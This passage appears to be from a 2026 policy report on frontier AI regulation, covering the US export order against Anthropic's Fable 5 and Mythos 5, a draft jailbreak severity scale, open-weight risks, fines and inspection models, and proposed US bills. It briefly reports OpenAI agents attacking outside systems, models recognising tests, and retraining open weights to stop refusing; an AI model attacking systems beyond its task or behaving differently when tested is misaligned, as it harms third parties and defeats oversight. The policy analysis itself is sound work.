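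Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and that Anthropic kept it available until the order arrived. They disagree about how much officials had explained and how serious the fault was. The best public evidence on the fault's seriousness favours the company. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon method led the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

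Anthropic chose and ran those tests itself, so they deserve some caution. But Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and she also thought the response was "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

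The government may have had concerns beyond the fault in Fable 5. The administration had earlier approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The firm named in press accounts denied this. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If officials mainly worried about who had Mythos, Anthropic's evidence about a minor fault in Fable 5 would not have reassured them.

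Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that such assessments were CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The two statements can both be true, since a model may be too dangerous to spread even with strong safeguards, but they leave unclear what finding justified the order.

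### Why Americans lost access too

The order didn't bar Americans from using the models. Anthropic cut off their access as well because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not its user's nationality.

A quick identity check would not have kept out every foreign user. Anthropic said the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a check caught 99%, a million would still have got through. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, so the company's only safe choice that evening was to switch the model off.

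Checking users' nationality was harder still because other companies also sold access to the model. Even a perfect check at Anthropic's login page would have missed a foreign employee who reached the model through an American company's coding tool. That company would have had to check its own staff, and until then few companies had any reason to record the nationality of each program's users.

A rule on who may use a model has to sort users by information that the companies distributing it already have, or give them time to collect it. Country of billing, employer and type of account would all have been workable criteria in June. They are less precise than nationality, since a foreign spy can work for an American firm, but an order based on any of them could have let most American customers keep using the model.

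### The return in two steps

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This solved the problem because each listed employer was responsible for its own people, so nobody had to check passports any longer. More than 100 US institutions got access, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

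How well a developer knows its users can matter as much as how well it filters their requests. Mythos 5 became available again even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the heavily filtered public version, which remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, and nobody could have drawn up such a list for Fable 5.

Lists also give power to whoever writes them. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

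Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved US organisations for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Some accounts date Fable 5's return to 18 June, but four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick that day about the model's "continued unavailability" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The controls lasted 18 days, which may explain the mistake.

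Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them without waiting for complaints;
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, for these models and future ones;
- tell the government about malicious activity.

He reserved the right to look at the decision again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, as Frenkel and Swanson reported.

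An official would find it hard to show that Anthropic had broken any of these promises, because they have no deadlines, no measure of success and no definition of malicious activity. Anthropic was a little more specific in its own announcement, where it promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, computing power for government research and staff to help with testing. The company also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

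Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that it was not immediately clear which change or assurance had persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. The next developer to face restrictions therefore can't tell what would satisfy officials, and might spend months improving its filters when their real concern is its customer list.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

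The order also depended on a new reading of export law. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer, but never receives the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought existing law did not cover it.

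Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might respond that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, since rivals can use distillation to imitate a model. The essay finds this argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the US as an export.

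Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. If Congress wants the power to limit access by nationality, it would do better to write that power into a statute than to leave courts to decide whether a chat is an export.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June the government and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a fault was. Officials spoke of a national security threat, while Anthropic spoke of a minor finding. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft scale that it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

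The assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain.** How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth.** For how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization.** Once someone knows the method, how much work and skill does a real attack take?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker learn the method?

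The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0, however easy or well known the method is. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

Amazon's finding in the June dispute would have rated CJS-0 on this scale if every other model could do the same thing, because the capability gain would have been zero. If the method opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials believed, it would have scored high on both gain and breadth. Within days, CAISI could have tested which was true by giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to competing models.

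If severity measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, a jailbreak's rating falls as those tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible for a single finding, but the baseline also rises whenever a company releases a stronger model. Jailbreaks of other companies' models then get lower ratings, even though attackers have gained more powerful tools. An authority could limit this effect by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, and moving the date only after deciding that defenders have caught up.

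The draft also doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a score. A developer has an interest in a low score, and a rival that reports a fault may want a high one. A score also doesn't determine when a government should intervene. A law could, for instance, allow officials to suspend public access only for a jailbreak that CAISI has confirmed at CJS-3 or above, and require them to restore it once the developer has shown that a fix works. An authority worried about who has the model, rather than about jailbreaks, would need a different test.

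### Duties to share

The rules discussed so far restrict access to models. An authority may also want a developer to give access to someone the developer would rather exclude, or to someone another government has excluded.

When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it chose 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial companies, and then added about 40 more US software companies. Foreign governments and businesses had no right to access, but they pressed for it because they wanted to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The list of 111 organisations would have met some of these requests, but the June order cut off foreign users entirely, and the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. On 1 July it was still unclear whether the EU would be included.

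European politicians concluded that they depended too much on Washington. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls the infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. A hospital that plans its defences around a model needs to know that it will keep its access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

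The EU has few legal means of obtaining access for defenders. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test models, but it doesn't entitle a Portuguese bank to scan its software with Mythos. A law could create that right, and would have to specify who qualifies, how soon after the first American customers they get access, which version they receive and what security they must have.

There are good reasons to keep the list short. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access (an invented figure), and that the organisations are independent of one another. The chance of at least one such failure in a year is:

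P(misuse) = 1 − 0.99^n

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of a security breach, the chance of at least one breach is about 11% for the original 12 partners, 67% for 111 organisations and 80% for 161. If better security cut each organisation's chance to 0.1%, the figure for 161 would fall to about 15%. A duty to share should therefore come with conditions such as named users, logs and a quick way to cut off an account.

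Leaving organisations out also does harm, which this sum does not include. Each excluded hospital or phone network keeps flaws that Mythos might have found. Attackers who get a comparable model later will look for those flaws first. The argument for sharing Mythos widely gets stronger as rival models approach its level.

A European duty to share could also conflict with an American order to withhold. An American company would then have to break one of the two laws, and would probably obey the government that could prosecute its staff. A European statute alone therefore can't secure access if the American government objects, but an agreement between the governments could. It might include a joint list modelled on Lutnick's annex. Each government would vouch for its own hospitals and banks, and neither could remove the other's from the list without giving reasons.

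### Open weights

Every tool described so far works only if the request passes through a computer that the developer or its seller controls. People run open-weight models on their own machines, so the developer can't close their accounts or read logs of what they do. They can also remove any filters that came with the model, retrain it so that it no longer refuses anything, and share the result.

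The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether open-weight models still in unrestricted use had the same capability as the model he had blocked. Anthropic's tests suggest that some might, at least on the tasks in Amazon's report. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 on those tasks, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that has published the weights of other Kimi models. If attackers can download an equally capable model, limiting access to the hosted one mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

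American export law widens this gap. It exempts software that its makers have distributed widely. Harvard Law Review described this exemption as a plausible defence even for Fable 5, but it fits weights that anyone can download much better. The government might therefore have had no power over an unfiltered model on a public website under the same rules that let it stop a filtered model on Anthropic's servers in under five hours.

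Licence terms still have some effect. A developer can publish weights on condition that nobody uses them for certain purposes, or that certain companies don't use them at all. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, for example, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. A bank or carmaker will usually obey such a term because it has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, but a ransomware gang won't. Enforcement also depends on the developer discovering a breach and caring enough to sue, so an authority that wants to rely on licences should be able to enforce the terms itself.

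Limits on hosting can be more effective, because large models need expensive machines. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so loading it requires at least 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want such a model rent it from a hosting company, which can check identities, filter requests and keep logs much as the original developer would. An authority could require these measures of any company that hosts a model above a certain level of capability. It could also require download sites to remove versions retrained to assist with attacks.

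These measures would stop casual misuse and make a small group's work slower and more expensive. They wouldn't stop a state or a criminal organisation with its own chips, or a host in a country without such rules. They also don't work for small models, because a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on an ordinary laptop.

The authority's best chance to limit an open-weight model is before its weights are published. An evaluation requirement for such a model should cover a version that testers have retrained to stop refusing harmful requests, since attackers will soon have one. If the results are bad, the developer could keep the model on its own servers for some months and let defenders use it to find and repair flaws before everyone has a copy.

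## Fines and orders to withdraw a model

By the time an authority proves that a developer skipped a test or released a model too early, the violation is often over. The authority can fine the company, or order it to restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can also deter companies that are never fined, if they expect to lose more by breaking the rule than they would gain.

### How large a fine has to be

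The economist Gary Becker gave the basic condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will comply if:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the authority penalises a violation, F is the penalty, and G is the gain the violator keeps. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine deters such a company as much as a $10 million fine that is certain.

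In May 2026, Anthropic stated a run rate of $47 billion, which is what it would earn in a year if sales stayed at that level. That is about $3.9 billion a month. If a company of this size skipped a required test, released a new model a month early, and earned a tenth of that month's revenue from the head start, G would be about $390 million.

California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Even if the state penalised every violation, the company would come out $389 million ahead. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, the highest percentage that the EU AI Act allows for model developers, would be about $1.4 billion. It would deter the company if:

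p > 0.39 / 1.41 ≈ 28%

An authority may struggle to reach 28%, because it has to detect the violation, prove it and then impose the fine. If it detects 40% of violations, proves 80% of those and imposes a fine in 80% of the proven cases, p is about 26%, and the company would still gain slightly by breaking the rule.

The calculation assumes that:

- the early release brings in a tenth of a month's revenue;
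- all of that revenue is profit;
- the authority imposes the maximum fine, based on the current run rate;
- the company weighs nothing but money.

The tenth is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share of a month's revenue gained | Gain | Chance of a penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $196 million | 14% |
| 10% | $392 million | 28% |
| 25% | $979 million | 69% |
| 40% | $1.57 billion | No chance is high enough |

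If the share were above 36%, the company would profit even if it were certain to pay the full fine. A developer that expects its new model to win customers from a rival might well estimate the share at more than 10%.

The assumption about the maximum fine overstates what the authority can impose. Article 101 of the EU Act bases the percentage on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the most it can owe is about $470 million, and the required chance of a penalty rises to 83%. The assumptions about profit and motives, however, make the required chance too high. Running a model is expensive, so the gain is smaller than the revenue, and a company may also worry about its reputation with customers and staff.

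An authority could confiscate the gain on top of the fine. A company that was caught would then lose F + G, and the required chance would fall from 28% to about 22%.

Some breaches are accidents, so nobody weighed the gain from them beforehand. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of their work, and that autonomous AI weakens both abilities. A fine can still affect how much a company spends on precautions. If a properly isolated test environment costs $20 million more than a poor one, a $1.4 billion fine makes the better one worth buying once the chance of a penalty exceeds 1.4%. A 3% fine is therefore much better at discouraging carelessness that saves little money than at delaying a profitable release. California's $1 million cap is too low to do either.

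### What the laws allow

| Law | Sanction | Who imposes or seeks it | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Order to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | European Commission | No |
| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | No known penalty |
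| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, in court | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Attorney General, in court | Not yet in force |

The Commission can fine a company if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act's main duties, gave a false or incomplete answer, or refused access to a model. It imposes the fine itself, and the company can then challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. An American attorney general, by contrast, has to persuade a judge before the company owes anything.

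SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to publish a required document, make a forbidden false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. The clause, as Public.Law reproduces it, has no rule for counting violations. If a company ignores its framework for 100 days, the state might count one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million.

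New York set higher fines for repeat offenders, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same maximum fines for Illinois. From January 2027, Illinois can act against false statements about catastrophic risk, but most other duties under its law, including incident reporting, start a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

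Some New York lawmakers already consider their state's amounts too low. Their proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would fine companies up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation could cost $90 million over 30 days. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* adds that a senior officer would have to certify the company's filings. Daily fines solve the problem of counting violations and give a company a reason to end a breach quickly. But in the example above, the early release earns about $13 million a day, so even the higher rate would be too low.

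California and Florida have both taken OpenAI to court. In August 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim depends on a law written for AI. The business practices law also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct, which could matter more to OpenAI than a penalty.

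Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. With that argument, the state largely avoids the difficulty that Reed and colleagues describe. If the state can persuade the court that any competent engineer would have expected trouble from the setup, it doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted 700 agents attacking that particular company.

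Before California sued, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

### When a higher fine changes nothing

Becker's condition treats p as a fixed number, but inspectors may inspect less when they think companies are behaving well. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this objection in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989), using the inspection game, a simple model of an inspector and a potential violator.

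In the game, a company decides whether to break a rule and an authority decides whether to inspect, each without knowing what the other will do. A company that breaks the rule earns G, and pays F if the authority inspects. An inspection costs the authority c, and catching a violation is worth B to it.

No combination of fixed choices by the authority and the company is stable. If the authority always inspected, the company would comply, and the authority would then save money by not inspecting. If it never inspected, the company would break the rule, and inspections would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for both to act unpredictably, with the authority inspecting and the company breaking the rule at rates where neither would gain by changing its behaviour.

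The company has nothing to gain either way when the expected fine equals its gain:

inspection rate = G / F

The authority has nothing to gain either way when the expected value of catching a violation equals the cost of looking:

violation rate = c / B

The fine appears only in the formula for the inspection rate. With G at $390 million and F at $1.4 billion, the authority inspects about 28% of releases. Suppose an inspection costs $2 million and the authority values catching a violation at $20 million (both invented figures). The company then breaks the rule in 10% of releases. If the legislature doubles the fine, the inspection rate falls to 14%, but the violation rate stays at 10%.

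In this model, a higher fine deters companies at first, but as violations become rarer, inspectors find less and look less often, until breaking the rule is as attractive as it was before. The model's violation rate does fall when inspections are cheaper, to 5% if an inspection costs $1 million instead of $2 million. Giving inspectors standing access to an AI developer's logs could make inspections cheaper, because they wouldn't have to negotiate for access each time.

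The result also depends on what the authority wants. If officials care about the size of the fines they collect, or if a large fine advances their careers, B rises with F, and higher fines do reduce violations.

More importantly, Tsebelis's result fails if the authority can commit to inspecting. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 30% of releases, chosen at random, and companies believe it. The expected fine is then about $420 million, which exceeds the $390 million gain, so companies comply. Doubling the fine would then be useful, because the authority could get the same compliance by inspecting 15% of releases.

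The authority has to keep inspecting as promised even after several years of finding nothing wrong, when a finance ministry may well see the inspections as waste. A legislature can make the promise more credible by putting the inspection rate into law and paying for the inspections with a levy on developers. Illinois has done something similar by requiring an audit every year, whatever the previous one found. Article 92 of the EU Act leaves the Commission to decide whether to evaluate a model, so a developer can't be sure that its model will ever be evaluated.

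The game also assumes that an inspection always finds the violation. If inspectors miss half of the violations, the committed authority has to inspect at least 56% of releases to deter the same company. Models sometimes recognise tests, and logs may be incomplete, so inspecting 30% of releases would probably be too little in practice.

### Small sanctions before large ones

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's sanctions in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion, which the regulator uses most, is at the base, followed by warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of the right to operate. The regulator should start near the bottom, move up if the company resists, and move back down if it cooperates.

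Starting with persuasion saves effort, because many companies comply once someone explains the problem. It also protects goodwill. A company that gets a large fine for an honest mistake may stop volunteering information, and authorities get much of their information about AI developers from the developers themselves. But persuasion works better when both sides know the authority can take stronger action.

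An authority that can only order a model withdrawn may never do so. If a developer filed a report two weeks late, few officials would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on. Courts might overturn the order, and customers would blame the authority for the disruption. The developer can anticipate this reluctance. Suppose a withdrawal would cost it $10 billion, but it sees only a 2% chance that officials would order one over a skipped test. The expected penalty is $200 million, less than the $390 million it would gain by releasing early. A 30% chance of a $1.4 billion fine has an expected cost of $420 million, which is enough to deter the developer even though the fine is much smaller than the cost of a withdrawal.

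Such an authority may also be too quick to use its harshest sanction when alarmed. American officials arguably were in June 2026, when their export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everyone.

The EU has most of a pyramid. From mildest to harshest, the Commission can:

1. talk to the developer informally;
2. demand information, and evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate;
3. hold a structured dialogue and make the developer's promises binding;
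4. order the developer to comply or reduce a risk;
5. impose a fine;
6. restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

The Act doesn't require the Commission to follow this sequence, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a structured dialogue normally comes before an order under Article 93. A binding commitment is a particularly useful middle step because the developer can propose a fix that its engineers know will work. Officials can then hold the developer to those terms, whereas a developer may rewrite its own safety framework.

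Threats can also be part of the pyramid. On 11 September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents before. Such warnings are easy to issue, but companies will take them less seriously if no action follows.

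California's AI law provides little besides modest penalties, so a company that can afford them has less reason to fear harsher sanctions later. A state could add sanctions more severe than a fine but less severe than a shutdown, such as barring a company from taking new customers or starting larger training runs until it fixes a fault. The US Federal Reserve did something similar when it capped the growth of the bank Wells Fargo.

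The pyramid can be slow. The Commission spent more than three months asking OpenAI and Anthropic questions, and developers can release several models in that time. A company can also appear cooperative in order to delay the next step. Ayres and Braithwaite didn't insist on starting at the bottom in every case, and an authority facing an immediate danger should skip steps. In ordinary cases, it can reduce delay by setting a deadline for each step.

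### Fines compared with orders

A fine leaves the model running, and a rich company can treat it as a cost of doing business. An order can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restricting a model could mean removing one function or limiting who may use it. Withdrawing it means no longer offering it to new customers, and recalling it means taking it away from those who already have it. The developer can do all of this with a hosted model, but can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

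An order to withdraw a model can also cost more than a fine. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $47 billion and earns a fifth of it in the EU. Losing the EU market would cost it about $780 million a month, so a two-month withdrawal would cost more than a fine of 3% of its annual revenue. The company can shorten the withdrawal by fixing the fault, but it would still owe a fine however quickly it repaired the damage.

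Ordering a developer to withdraw a model also harms its customers. A bank that built its fraud checks on the model has to replace it at short notice, even though the bank broke no rule. If the authority turns out to be wrong, it can refund a fine with interest, but it can't give customers back the months they spent without the model. Officials should therefore choose the narrowest order that removes the danger. If the problem is a model's cyberattack capabilities, the authority can have those shut off and let the translation service keep running.

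An EU withdrawal would also keep the model only from European customers, so an attacker elsewhere could still use it against European targets. A fine based on worldwide turnover has a wider reach, because the company can't reduce it by moving its sales to other countries. An authority could combine the two by ordering the company to fix the fault everywhere and fining it if it refuses. Article 101 allows a fine for disobeying a measure under Article 93, so the EU's strongest order also depends on the threat of a fine.

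Neither sanction affects individual managers directly. Rep. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, but fear of prosecution could make employees hide mistakes. The law firm lists two other bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Victims have a strong reason to look for the culprit, so private lawsuits could make penalties more likely without more inspectors.

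### What American officials would have to prove

Several proposals in Congress would create federal sanctions. They differ most in who could stop a model and what that person would first have to show.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation |
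| AI Safety Board bill | A board in the Commerce Department | For late access, that the developer missed the date |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind, above a set level of harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | That the system caused a specified catastrophic incident |

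The Senate draft came from talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would create a legal duty, called a duty of care, to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test the developer's products.

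Asking the developer for proof would help officials, since the developer has most of the evidence. But Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). Officials would face the same difficulty with a duty to test models "adequately". The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests and had published no text by mid-September (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

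Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the AI Safety Board bill on 24 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would create a permanent board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Developers would have to give access to a model 45 days before release. Officials could prove a breach from the dates of access and release, without showing that the model was dangerous. However, the fine is small compared with the revenue from an early release. A company that gave no access would owe up to $11.25 million for one violation over the full 45 days. On the earlier assumption about revenue, it would earn nearly $590 million by releasing 45 days early.

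Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to block a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and exceed the thresholds in California's law ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people killed or seriously injured). It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

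Imminence would probably be the hardest part to prove. Tests can show that a model is able to attack a power grid, but officials can only forecast whether someone will use it that way in the next few weeks. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused damage on the required scale. Officials would therefore have to argue from test results and smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

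Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would help somewhat by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the evaluators would need no licence, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). After days of criticism, Anthropic said the wording on which state laws the bill would override was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

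Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to block, but its argument for involving a judge is fair because officials never published the finding behind the June order against Fable 5. A judge would make them present their evidence and let the company answer it.

Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to justify calling the risk imminent, but wouldn't need a judge's permission first. Because the order could cover internal use, it could also apply to models that the developer never planned to sell, against which a European recall is weakest.

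The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after an AI system had caused a catastrophic incident. Officials could prove that an incident had happened more easily than they could prove a future risk, but the order would come only after people had been harmed.

The choice between the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft is largely about what happens while a court considers the case. If the government can block first, a harmless model may be unavailable for weeks. If it has to win in court first, a dangerous model may stay in use for the same time. Let q be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm it would do while the court decides, and L the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking first is better if:

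q × H > (1 − q) × L

Suppose the case takes two months and blocking a harmless model costs $780 million. If the possible harm is $1 billion, the minimum in Anthropic's draft, officials should block the model before the case is decided only if they think it is at least 44% likely to be dangerous. If the harm could reach $20 billion, about a 4% chance is enough. A rule that always requires a judge's permission first therefore works worst when the possible harm is largest.

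Any of these bills would need support from both parties or the president's signature. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities below the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. In December, lawmakers still disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws at all, AP reported.

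A compromise could let the Commerce Secretary block a model for 14 days on a written finding. The order would then lapse unless a judge extended it. For the first order, the Secretary would need only credible evidence of a serious danger, such as a successful attack in a government test. To extend it, the government would have to show that the danger was probably real and that no narrower restriction would work.

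## Chips, contracts and approvals as leverage

Most of the proposals in Congress would require officials to prove something about a model's danger before they could stop it. An authority can sometimes avoid that burden by controlling something the developer needs, such as chips, a government contract or permission to change its corporate structure. It can use this control as leverage by granting what the developer needs, withholding it or attaching conditions to it. If it attaches conditions, an official has to show only that the developer hasn't met one of them.

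Three tests indicate how strong a piece of leverage is:

- how much the developer needs the thing;
- whether it can get it elsewhere;
- whether the authority can afford to withhold it.

A developer that cares only about money will accept a condition if:

w × (1 − s) × V > C

A developer would accept a condition on chips, a contract or an approval if its expected loss from not complying, w(1 − s)V, exceeds C, the cost of meeting the condition. V is what the developer would lose by going without the item, s is the share of that loss it could avoid by turning to another source, and w is the chance that the authority would withhold the item. Suppose, with invented figures, that an approval is worth $2 billion, the developer could recover half of that elsewhere, and it sees a 50% chance of refusal. Its expected loss is $500 million, so it would accept tests that cost $400 million. If lobbying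 cuts the chance of refusal to 30%, the expected loss falls to $300 million and the developer would reject the tests.

### Why chips are easier to track than software

Unlike a model's weights, which a thief can copy onto a hard drive, a chip can be in only one place at a time. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips, in buildings that draw enormous amounts of power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses.

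Few companies make AI chips. Belfield compares the chips with goods that governments control because they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

Belfield proposes that governments let a company build up a large stock of the newest chips only if it accepts oversight. The company would tell the government before a large training run and report on its security. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. They could also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run. This test would show auditors whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing. He would later extend the scheme to countries, so that only those with certified regulation could import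 the chips.

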